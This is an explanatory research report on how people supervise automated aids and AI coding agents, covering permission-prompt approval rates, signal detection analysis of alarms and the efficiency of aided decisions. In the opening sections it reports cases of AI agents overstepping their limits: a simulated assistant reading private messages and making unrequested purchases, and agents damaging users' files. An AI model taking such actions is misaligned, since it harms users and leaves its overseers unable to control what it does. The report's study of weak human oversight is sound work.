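Some of the highest published agreement rates come from coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on the user's computer. Many of them ask for permission before they act, and approving a request is a form of agreement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands.

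The figure is compatible with both reflexive clicking and excellent judgment. If 99% of the requested commands are safe, 10 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. Users reject 30 of every 1,000, and those 30 could include all of the dangerous commands or none of them. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%, and the reason for the rise is also unclear. The agent may have started requesting fewer dangerous commands, or users may have become worse at spotting them or more willing to approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

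The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. But plans may be easier to understand than commands, more often wrong, or more worth arguing about. Any of these would lead to more rejections, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell which did.

Many actions also never trigger a permission prompt. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that about half of active command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands in advance. The remaining prompts are riskier than average if these rules cover mostly routine commands, and the users who answer them are more careful than average if the least careful users switch prompts off. Users also supervise agents by interrupting them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s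 Claude Code* describes experienced users who approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as small.

To learn more, researchers need to know which requests people should have refused. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, simulated a day in which an AI assistant took 18 actions. Of these, 11 were necessary for the user's stated goals and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the others. If the necessary actions are the ones people should accept, these average rates give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of −0.66.

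The overall approval rate in this group was 73%. If only one action in 100 had been excessive, the same two acceptance rates would have produced an overall rate of 94%, which would have hidden the fact that participants approved 40% of the excessive actions. If excessive actions were that rare, people might well approve even more of them. The 40% figure also depends on which actions count as excessive. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people might welcome. Without that action, the rate falls to 32%.

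Anthropic also ran an experiment in which approving was known to be the wrong answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands. The experiment gives much better evidence of overreliance than the 97% approval rate, because it measures F directly. But the testers weren't working on their own code, so a careless approval would have done them less harm than it would do a real user.

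The result still isn't enough to calculate d′, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands. If they rejected 0.5% of them, d′ was about 1.5. If they rejected 3%, the rate at which ordinary users reject prompts of all kinds, d′ was about 0.8. If they rejected 13.6%, d′ was zero.

The same gap makes changes over a session hard to interpret. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have stopped reading closely, which would lower sensitivity, or become more willing to approve, which would shift the criterion. If only the criterion shifted and d′ stayed at 0.8, rejections of safe commands would also have fallen, from about 4% to under 1%. If those rejections instead stayed at 3%, d′ would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2.

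Both kinds of problem appear in user reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents working with files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, which is the most extreme criterion possible. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt gave users too little information to judge the action, which limits sensitivity. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

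Poor prompts can also lead people to stop checking. Users who can't make sense of the prompts may have good reason to turn them off if the agent is usually right, unless its errors are harmful enough to outweigh its reliability. Urging these users to be careful would mostly make them reject more safe commands, but showing them which files a command will change could help them reject the dangerous ones.

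## How do people respond to alarms that are sometimes wrong?

Alarms give simpler advice than AI systems do, because they either sound or stay quiet. A power plant operator has other work and looks closely at a gauge mainly when an alarm sounds. Designers usually set an alarm's criterion, the threshold at which it sounds, to give the best balance of hits and false alarms for the alarm on its own. *Systems with Human Monitors*, the 1985 model of an alarm and an operator with partly overlapping evidence, shows that this threshold is not the best one for the two together.

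### Two detectors and one threshold

Suppose an alarm with a d′ of 2 monitors 1,000 cases, 100 of them real faults, and missing a fault is nine times as bad as a needless shutdown. Cases without a fault are nine times as common as faults, which exactly offsets the greater harm of a miss, so an alarm that triggered shutdowns by itself should have a neutral criterion.

Suppose an operator, also with a d′ of 2, looks at the process only when the alarm sounds and then makes the best decision possible. The operator can dismiss a false alarm but can't catch a fault that the alarm misses. False alarms therefore do less harm than before, while misses do as much as before, so the alarm should sound more readily. In the table, each needless shutdown counts as 1 and each missed fault as 9, and the operator's evidence is assumed to be independent of the alarm's.

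| Alarm's criterion | Times it sounds | Cost, alarm alone | Cost with operator | Cost with hurried operator (d′ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 227 | 286 | 230 | 258 |
| −0.5 | 371 | 338 | 202 | 255 |

The more lenient alarm performs worse alone but better with an operator. It also sounds 144 more times. If the extra checks hurry the operator enough to lower their d′ to 1.5, the cost rises from 202 to 255, which is higher than with the neutral alarm and an unhurried operator. This is why the 1985 paper predicts large gains from considering the operator's workload when setting alarms. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, write that the 1985 analysis also implies that the pair may outperform the person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

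An operator who waits for the alarm also misses the faults that the alarm misses. Even a perfect response to the neutral alarm would catch only 84% of the faults.

### Rare events and the "cry wolf" effect

Consider an alarm with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, for an event that occurs in 1% of cases. Its d′ is 3.3, which is very good. In 10,000 cases, it produces these results:

| | Event | No event | Total |
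|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Alarm is quiet | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are true. Researchers call this share the positive predictive value. The negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct, is 99.95%. If the event occurred in half of all cases, the same alarm would be right 95% of the times it sounded.

An operator with no other evidence should respond to this alarm only if ignoring a real event is more than 5.2 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the operator should ignore every alarm. Raising the threshold until half of the alarms were true would reduce the hit rate from 95% to about 81%. Designers of safety systems rarely accept that many misses, so operators get many false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe mention systems that predict conflicts between aircraft, where well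 over half of the alarms may be false.

People who have heard many false alarms often respond slowly to the next one or ignore it, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Some of this behavior is optimal under signal detection theory, even though it can look careless, because the best criterion for responding is stricter when real events are rare.

But people don't follow the recommended policy closely. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, summarise two experiments from 1995. In one, people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were. In the other, 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true, and most participants responded to about that percentage of them, which is called probability matching. Only about 10% responded to all alarms or none, which is more rational. If 75% of alarms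 are true, an operator who can't tell which will be right 75% of the time by responding to all of them, but only 63% of the time by responding to a random 75%.

Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments with 256 people, who did a quality-control task with an alarm alongside other work. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group. When participants couldn't check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most left many unanswered. When they could check the underlying data, the cry-wolf effect shrank greatly, and it stayed small even when checking took more effort. However, Schuler (2024), reviewing the experiments in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, notes that adding another task led people to ignore more alarms again. Giving operators access to the data therefore helps only if they also have time to look at it.

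### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

An operator can follow an alarm by acting when it sounds and by doing other work when it is quiet. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, proposed treating these as separate forms of trust, called compliance and reliance. This report calls the second "reliance on silence" to distinguish it from reliance in general. In Meyer's experiment, students monitored a simulated production process with a warning light. They partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but those with uninformative warnings kept responding to them throughout. The warnings were hardest to ignore when they were built into the display the students were judging.

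In theory, compliance should depend only on how often the alarm is right when it sounds, and reliance on silence should depend only on how often it is right when quiet. The operator in the rare-event example should doubt most alarms but relax completely between them. If people behaved this way, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance on silence.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this prediction with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching for failures on a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. A failure occurred in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but sounded falsely on 32 trials. The fourth group's alarm never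 sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were therefore right on 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ for detecting failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure that set off the alarm | 0.91* | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Correct silences accepted | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
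| Wrong messages accepted | – | – | 35% of alarms | 5% of silences |

*Time to report failures on the corresponding trials, without an alarm.

As predicted, students with the miss-prone alarm responded to every true alarm as fast as those with the perfect alarm, but they were more doubtful when it was quiet. False alarms caused wider problems. They slowed responses to true alarms, and students with the false-alarm-prone system also did worse at the joystick task before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they were watching the gauge instead of relying on the alarm. Their average joystick error was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group (not a significant difference) and about 100 to 130 for the other two groups.

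The bottom two rows and the responses to true alarms also show how students judged the doubtful messages. An alarm from the false-alarm-prone system and a silence from the miss-prone system were equally trustworthy, as each was right 40 times out of 72. Yet students accepted 93% of the correct alarms and 35% of the wrong ones, compared with 82% of the correct silences and 5% of the wrong ones. These averages give a criterion for accepting the message of −0.55 for alarms and +0.36 for silences, and a d′ for telling correct messages from wrong ones of 1.9 for alarms and 2.6 for silences. Students were much more suspicious of silence and also better at telling when it was wrong, perhaps because a missed failure stayed on the gauge for at least 18 seconds.

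Students with the false-alarm-prone system may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alarm, rather than because they distrusted the system's silence. The system was quiet on only 8 of its 80 trials, so they knew that an alarm was almost certainly coming and that they would need to check it. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but doubt it, because these students took longer than the others to respond. The researchers also suggest that the frequent noise was distracting, or that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and reduce trust in the whole system.

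Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler removed most of these differences in a later experiment, reported in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. They had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images. A red cue meant that the digit was present and a green cue meant that it was absent, so both messages were equally visible. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right. The researchers measured compliance by how far a red cue lowered a student's criterion compared with trials without cues, and reliance on silence by how far a green cue raised it.

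In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. Students relied on them when red cues were right 95% of the time, but gave them no weight when red cues were right only 75% of the time. The accuracy of green cues had no significant effect on compliance with red ones. Noise and visibility can't easily explain this pattern. But each comparison included only 30 students, so the experiment could have failed to detect a modest effect of misses on compliance. In a separate experiment, reported in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer found that false-alarm-prone systems led people to re-check both alarms and silences more often when the risk was high.

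More false alarms don't always worsen performance. Wickens and Colcombe ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, who did a joystick task while watching a display of nearby aircraft. In the first, the basic version of the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses per 80 aircraft. In the second, it made 16 false alarms and only 4 misses. The pilots in the second experiment had less joystick error (245 compared with 274) and a much higher d′ for detecting conflicts (3.38 compared with 1.89). The theory predicts the lower joystick error if fewer misses let pilots look at the display less. The rise in the pilots' d′ is harder to explain, because the alert's own d′ rose only from 1.33 to 1.54, and Wickens and Colcombe don't settle on an explanation. The two experiments used different pilots, so some of the difference may not be due to the alerts.

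Colcombe's dissertation reports the opposite result. In four experiments with a display of this kind, alerts with more false alarms made people worse at their other task. The share of alarms that are false probably matters. In the study by Wickens and Colcombe, about 70% of the alarms in the false-alarm-prone version were true, compared with 56% in the study by Dixon and colleagues. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to systems where most alarms are false.

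Schuler pooled 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing a second task. For every 10-point rise in the share of alarms that were true, the share people accepted without checking rose by about 7 points. For every 10-point rise in the share of silences that were correct, the share they accepted rose by about 9 points. The two slopes did not differ significantly, so people seem to adjust about equally to both kinds of error. But Schuler compared responses to alarms only with the accuracy of alarms, and responses to silences only with the accuracy of silences, so the analysis can't show whether false alarms also weaken reliance on silence. The controlled experiments are better evidence on that question.

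### Telling users which way the alarm errs

If people misjudge an alarm because they have to learn its errors from experience, telling them about these errors might help. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 people who searched sonar images for naval mines. An automated target recogniser drew a box around anything it classed as a mine. Its d′ stayed at 2 and its accuracy at 83%, but the researchers changed its criterion between blocks.

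| Recogniser's setting | False alarms (50 images without a mine) | Misses (50 images with a mine) | Boxes that were right | Images without boxes that were clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 11 | 87% | 80% |
| Lenient | 12 | 5 | 79% | 88% |

The experimenters told half of the participants which setting the recogniser was using and how often to expect false alarms. Uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine when the recogniser was lenient, with their criterion (c) falling from 1.12 to 1.01. Informed participants kept about the same criterion (1.12 and 1.09) and trusted the recogniser more.

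One would expect a steady criterion from people who used the information sensibly. The lenient recogniser draws more boxes, which tends to make users report more mines. But each box is less likely to be right, and a user who knows this will accept fewer of them. An overall c can't confirm that this happened, because it combines responses to images with and without boxes. The instructions were also misleading, because they gave the false-alarm rate as 12% or 24% of trials. These were the rates for images without mines, and the shares of all trials were half as high.

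In this experiment, information about the recogniser's setting and errors changed participants' trust and criterion but made them no better at telling mines from harmless objects. The recogniser didn't help much either. Participants were right 84% of the time in an unaided block after some practice, compared with 81% and 82% when they had the recogniser. Their sensitivity was significantly lower with the lenient setting than in that unaided block.

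### Trust, self-confidence and feedback

According to one common account, people decide whether to follow an alarm by comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves and going with whichever is higher. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this account with 80 students, who judged from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty. Working alone, the students had an average d′ of 1.79. Half then got an aid that was better at the task than they were, and half got one that was worse. In the main part of the experiment, half of each group learned after every decision whether it had been right.

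| | d′ of the aid alone | d′ with the aid, no feedback | d′ with the aid and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better aid | 2.6 | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| Worse aid | 1.05 | 1.60 | 1.61 |

The students rated their trust in the better aid at 3.35 out of 5 and their confidence in their own unaided judgment at 3.48, although the aid was far more accurate. Trust after training predicted how much they later relied on the aid's "pass" message, the equivalent here of an alarm staying silent (a correlation of 0.31), and how sensitive their final decisions were (0.32). Self-confidence predicted neither, which counts against the idea that people weigh their trust in an aid against their confidence in themselves. Feedback made students follow the better aid more and improved their decisions, but it didn't raise their trust ratings. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they let a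 poor one influence them somewhat and are reluctant to rely entirely on a good one.

They also conclude that students should have ignored the worse aid, because their d′ fell from 1.79 to about 1.6 when they used it. But even a weak aid is useful if its mistakes are independent of the user's. For an aid that is right 70% of the time, a student with a d′ of 1.79 should move their criterion by about 0.47 towards each message. Students with feedback came close to that, moving theirs by 0.6 and 0.5 on average. If they had also judged the bars as well as they did alone, their d′ would have risen to about 2.0. So if the mistakes were independent, d′ probably fell mainly because students looked less carefully once they had an aid, or applied their criterion less consistently, rather than because they followed the aid too much.

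### Do graded warnings help?

An ordinary alarm gives the same signal for a near-certain fault as for a doubtful one. A likelihood alarm has several thresholds and gives graded warnings, such as yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one. This can help because operators can respond to the red warnings and ignore or check the yellow ones.

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms on people who did a tracking task while judging whether sets of four numbers came from a "signal" source. They concluded that graded alarms can help people divide their attention and don't necessarily add to their load. The experiment had only six participants, though each did thousands of trials. Schuler notes that graded alarms beat ordinary ones only when the tracking task was difficult.

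A larger test shows more clearly how people use the grades. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders while deciding which of 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, to repair. All three alarm systems had a d′ of 1.7 and gave 68 alerts, but they divided the alerts differently.

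| System | Alert | Number given | Share that were true | Number responded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students couldn't inspect the containers, so these responses imply about 35 wrong decisions on alerts with the binary system, 22 with the three-stage system and 18 with the four-stage system. Students with the binary system would have made only 29 wrong decisions if they had ignored every alarm, but they responded to a little over half, much as people did in the earlier experiments on probability matching. The graded systems reduced needless repairs but did not significantly reduce how many faulty containers students let through, which is usually the more dangerous error.

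Evidence from cockpit displays is less favourable. Wickens and Colcombe gave pilots a three-level alert in some sessions and an ordinary one in others. The third level did not make them generally better at detecting conflicts, and in the first experiment it increased their joystick error from 265 to 282. It marked aircraft that would pass three or four miles away, near the three-mile limit for a conflict, so pilots learned that a case was borderline but got no help deciding it. Colcombe likewise found that graded alerts didn't offset the harm of extra false alarms. Schuler describes a simulated search for enemy submarines in which a graded display changed people's response bias but not their sensitivity.

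Even where graded alarms work, the extra levels may not be the reason. Students with the four-stage system responded to most amber alerts and almost no yellow ones, so they were in effect using a binary alarm with a higher threshold. *Do we really need more stages?* compared the systems directly and found that a strict binary alarm and the four-stage system both improved the combined sensitivity of person and alarm over a lenient binary alarm. The strict alarm also led to the fewest missed faults of any system, even though it misses more faults itself than a lenient one. This is probably because people respond to a larger share of alarms when most of them are true, and a fault the alarm detects is still missed if the operator ignores the alarm.

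## How close do people come to the best use of a decision aid?

If researchers know how well a person and an aid each perform alone, they can calculate the best the two could do together and compare it with what people achieve. Studies usually find that people do better with a good aid than without one, but worse than if they had followed it every time.

### The contingent criterion model

In *A contingent criterion model of computer assisted detection* (1985), Robinson and Sorkin worked out how best to use a contingent criterion, a cut-off that moves with the aid's message. How far the cut-off should move depends on how often that message is right.

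Suppose a screener with an unaided d′ of 1.9 uses a program with a d′ of 3. Both are neutral, half of the bags contain a weapon, and the two kinds of error are equally bad. The program is then right 93% of the time, whichever message it shows. After "weapon", the odds against a weapon are about 0.067 to 0.933, so β* is 0.072. The best criterion is the logarithm of β* divided by the screener's own d′, which is −1.39. After "harmless", it is +1.39.

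A screener can catch a weapon in two ways: by searching after the program has flagged it, or by searching although the program has missed it. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* adds these together to get the best possible hit rate, and does the same for false alarms:

HR* = HR(aid) × Φ(d′/2 − c₊*) + [1 − HR(aid)] × Φ(d′/2 − c₋*)

FAR* = FAR(aid) × Φ(−d′/2 − c₊*) + [1 − FAR(aid)] × Φ(−d′/2 − c₋*)

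Here d′ is the user's unaided sensitivity, c₊* is the best criterion after "yes" and c₋* is the best criterion after "no". In the example, the screener should search 99% of the weapons that the program flags and 33% of those it misses, along with 67% of the harmless bags that it flags and 1% of those it clears. These rates give an overall hit rate of 94.6% and an overall false-alarm rate of 5.4%, for an aided d′ of 3.2.

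So even a person who uses this program perfectly lets two-thirds of its mistakes through and is right only slightly more often than the program alone (94.6% against 93.3%). A screener who overrules the program badly can lose much more accuracy than one who overrules it well can gain.

If one error is worse than the other, both cut-offs move in the same direction. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives an example in which user and aid each have a d′ of 1 and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The user's best cut-off is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after an alert and +0.31 after silence. Measured in ln β, the gap between the last two depends only on the aid, not on the user's sensitivity or the costs. But the cut-off itself, c, is ln β divided by the user's d′, so a user with half the sensitivity should move it twice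 as far.

### What other strategies would achieve

The contingent criterion is one of several strategies researchers use as benchmarks. The table shows seven of them applied to the same screener and program. HR is the hit rate, and where the table gives a formula for HR, the false-alarm rate follows the same formula.

| Strategy | Formula | Aided d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight both parties' graded evidence ideally | d′ = √(d′user² + d′aid²) | 3.55 | 96% |
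| Weight both parties' graded evidence equally | d′ = (d′user + d′aid)/√2 | 3.46 | 96% |
| Best contingent criterion | As above | 3.22 | 95% |
| Say yes if either party says yes | HR = 1 − (1 − HRuser)(1 − HRaid) | 3.03 | 88% |
| Let the better party decide | d′ = the larger of the two | 3.00 | 93% |
| Follow the aid as often as it is right (probability matching) | HR = R × HRaid + (1 − R) × HRuser, where R is the aid's accuracy | 2.90 | 93% |
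| Settle disagreements by coin flip | HR = ½(HRuser + HRaid) | 2.36 | 88% |

For comparison, the screener alone is right 83% of the time. The coin flip does poorly because the program is usually right when it and the screener disagree. In 1,000 bags, they disagree about 215 times, and the program is right in 160 of those cases. A coin flip picks the screener's wrong answer in about half of those 160.

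Saying yes whenever either the screener or the aid does yields a surprisingly high d′ for a strategy that is right only 88% of the time. The strategy combines the two sources fairly well but leads to far too many searches. Aided d′ therefore measures how much information a strategy preserves, and the screener can still waste that information by placing the criterion badly.

The top two strategies need an aid that reveals how strong its evidence is. An aid that shows only "weapon" or "harmless" throws some of that away, which is why the best contingent criterion falls short of ideal weighting. Meyer and Kuchar estimated the size of this loss. They calculated the best possible result for many pairs of user and aid, choosing the aid's threshold to suit the pair, and then fitted a simple formula:

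aided d′ ≈ √(d′user² + d′aid² − 0.3 × d′user × d′aid)

The formula accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the exact values. It gives 3.30 for the screener and program, a little above the 3.22 calculated directly.

Meyer and Kuchar found that combining a user and an aid helps most when the two are about equally good. If each has a d′ of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. If the aid's d′ is 2 instead, the best combined result is 2.06, so the user adds almost nothing. An aid with a d′ of 0.5 also adds almost nothing, since it raises the best result only to 1.08. When the user and the aid are unequal, even a modest error in how much the user follows the aid can make the pair perform worse than the better of the two alone.

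### The dot-colour experiments

Bartlett and McCarley compared real users with all seven benchmarks. They asked participants to imagine being geologists sorting mineral samples and to judge whether blue or orange dots were more common in each image. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour, so the answer was rarely obvious.

In three experiments, 113 participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3. They practised both ways first and were told that the aid was right 93% of the time. After every image, they learned whether they had been right. The aid named a colour in all three experiments, and in the first and third it also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". In the third, participants also earned or lost points for each answer.

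The aid raised d′ by 0.54 across the three experiments. In the first, hits (counting orange as the signal) rose from 82% to 90% and false alarms fell from 14% to 10%. Participants were therefore right about 90% of the time with the aid, but they could have reached 93% by copying it without looking at the images.

Participants' average d′ was 1.00 below ideal weighting, 0.69 below the best contingent criterion and 0.29 below letting the better party decide, but 0.27 above the coin-flip strategy. Probability matching came closest to their performance, overestimating d′ by only 0.11.

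Participants were probably not matching probabilities, though. Probability matching would produce a very lenient criterion after one message and a very strict one after the other, and participants' criteria were about 1.4 less extreme in each direction. Their d′ happened to be similar to what matching would produce. Bartlett and McCarley still suggest that designers could use probability matching to predict roughly how well people will do with an aid.

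The evidence-strength numbers made no measurable difference. Sensitivity rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments that included them and by 0.55 in the one that didn't. Yet the numbers were very informative. Given how the researchers generated them, "Orange 2.14" was right more than 99% of the time, while "Orange 0.3" was right only about 71% of the time. Without doing any arithmetic, a user with a d′ of 1.9 who copied the aid whenever the number was above about 0.5, and otherwise ignored it, would be right 95.4% of the time. That is better than the best possible response to the colour alone.

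Participants knew only that higher numbers meant greater accuracy, so the presentation might have been the obstacle. Bartlett and McCarley tested this in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* by varying the format. They tried raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions, and words combined with a spatial display, according to Bartlett's *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018). Participants still used the aid very inefficiently in every format. Some results for likelihood alarms are more favourable, but an alarm's extra levels can also help people decide what to check first, and these participants had only one thing to look at.

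### Knives, faces and human partners

Judging dots is an artificial task, and people might use an aid more sensibly when the images are meaningful. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) tested this with coloured X-ray images of bags, some of which contained a knife. The aid was again right 93% of the time. Participants' aided performance was closest to the coin flip, the least efficient benchmark, so they did worse than the people who had judged dots. The result was similar across three experiments that varied when the aid's message appeared, how certain participants could be about what they were looking for, and how often a bag contained a knife.

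*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five earlier experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a facial recognition system. Performance was again closest to the least efficient models. The same shortfall appears with dots, knives and faces, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one task.

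People may be better at combining their judgment with another person's than with an aid's. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people working with an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of human collaborators, even though the aid had a d′ of 3 and displayed its level of certainty. Two people who disagree can discuss it and may find out whose view was better, while an aid that shows one number offers much less to discuss.

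### Better aids, harder tasks

People fall furthest short of the best use of a decision aid when the aid could help them most. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved performance and the weakest did not, but people came close to the best possible use of the weakest aid and fell far short with the best one. People who underuse every aid will come close to the best use of an almost worthless one without any extra skill, because the best way to use it is to ignore most of its advice.

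Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, assigned 127 participants to an easier or harder version of a detection task, with a more or less reliable aid. Participants performed below the best possible level in every condition, and furthest below it when the aid was most reliable and when the task was most difficult. They made substantially more wrong decisions than they would have with the best use of the aid. The researchers conclude that people don't increase their dependence on the aid enough when it gets better or their own task gets harder.

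Both patterns could arise if users moved their criterion by the same amount towards the aid's message, whatever the aid and the task. The table shows how often users who move it by 0.6 would be right, compared with users who move it by the best amount. The signal is present in half of the cases and the aid is neutral.

| | Aid right 60% of the time | Aid right 85% | Aid right 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
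| Easier task (d′ = 2), best shift | 84.6% | 90.7% | 96.7% |
| Easier task, shift of 0.6 | 82.9% | 90.2% | 93.4% |
| Harder task (d′ = 1), best shift | 70.6% | 85.5% | 96.0% |
| Harder task, shift of 0.6 | 70.3% | 80.4% | 84.8% |

With the best aid and the harder task, accuracy is 11 percentage points lower with the fixed shift than with the best shift. The best shift is 3.2, more than five times as large as the fixed one, because the user's own evidence is weak and the aid's is strong. With the weakest aid and the easier task, the fixed shift is too large, and users are right 82.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% without any aid. Real users do adjust to an aid's quality to some extent, so a fixed shift exaggerates what they do, but it reproduces underuse of good aids and overuse of poor ones without assuming two separate faults.

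Difficulty also affects how much an aid can help, which is separate from how efficiently people use it. A novice can gain more than an expert from the same aid and still get a smaller share of its potential benefit. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, novices detected more with a diagnostic aid than without it, while certified screeners, who were much better at the task, did not improve. The difference between the two groups' gains fell just short of statistical significance.

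A bad aid can slow people down. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 36 students classify shapes as more like a circle or more like an ellipse. Students were slower with an aid that was right half the time, and therefore useless, than with no aid. An aid that was right 82% of the time helped with the difficult shapes. But even when its advice was correct, it did not make the students process the shapes more efficiently, according to a measure based on response times.

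Zhang and colleagues excluded four students for not engaging with the task, because they were right less than half of the time when the better aid gave wrong advice about difficult shapes. But some of these students may have been using the aid well. According to signal detection theory, if mistakes are independent, anyone whose own d′ for those shapes was below about 1.7 should have accepted more than half of that wrong advice.

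### Shifting a criterion or giving up the decision

People who use an aid inefficiently might look at every case but move their criterion too little in response to the aid, or they might sometimes defer to it completely and at other times ignore it.

An observer may find it hard to tell these habits apart. The table compares two users of the program from the earlier example, each with a d′ of 1.9. One defers to the program on a random half of all bags and decides the rest alone, which has the same result as settling disagreements by coin flip. The other always moves the criterion by 0.54 towards the program's message.

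| | Agreement rate | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defers on half of the bags | 89% | 91% | 59% | 88% |
| Shifts the criterion by 0.54 | 89% | 93% | 34% | 91% |

Both users agree with the program equally often, but the second catches far more of its mistakes. That user overrules the program mainly when a bag looks very different from what the message suggests. The first user is just as likely to defer on a bag with an obvious weapon as on a doubtful one, and so ignores good evidence.

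Bartlett and McCarley couldn't separate these accounts by how well they fitted the data from the dot experiments. They scored each model on fit, with a penalty for complexity and lower scores being better. The shifting model scored 2,375 and the best version of the deferring model scored 2,374. A difference of at least 3 would have counted as considerable evidence. The model in which the better party decides scored 2,652, and the model in which the answer is yes whenever either party says yes scored 4,120. Bartlett and McCarley still preferred the shifting model, because the deferring model fitted well only if participants' rates of deferring were spread evenly from never to always. People differ in how much they depend on an aid, but it would be odd if they had no common tendency.

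In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments in which participants decided from numerical readings whether a signal was present. One group's readings were harder to tell apart than the other's. The researchers added a third model, in which a person chooses at random on each trial between shifting the criterion and deferring outright to the aid, and it fitted best. The contingent criterion model, though a good account of what people should do, therefore doesn't fully explain their behavior.

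A mixture would also explain why people lose more than their average shift suggests. Bartlett and McCarley fitted the shifting model to the dot experiments and estimated that participants moved their criterion by 0.54 after one message and 0.60 after the other. The best shift was 1.19, which corresponds to an unaided d′ of about 2.2. Someone with that d′ who always shifted by the average, 0.57, would reach about 3.0 with the aid, compared with a best possible 3.4. But participants' d′ actually rose by 0.54, which would take them from 2.2 to only about 2.7. By this rough estimate, shifting too little accounts for around half of the shortfall. The rest could come from deferring on some trials, from differences between people that don't show in the average, or from looking less carefully when an aid is present.

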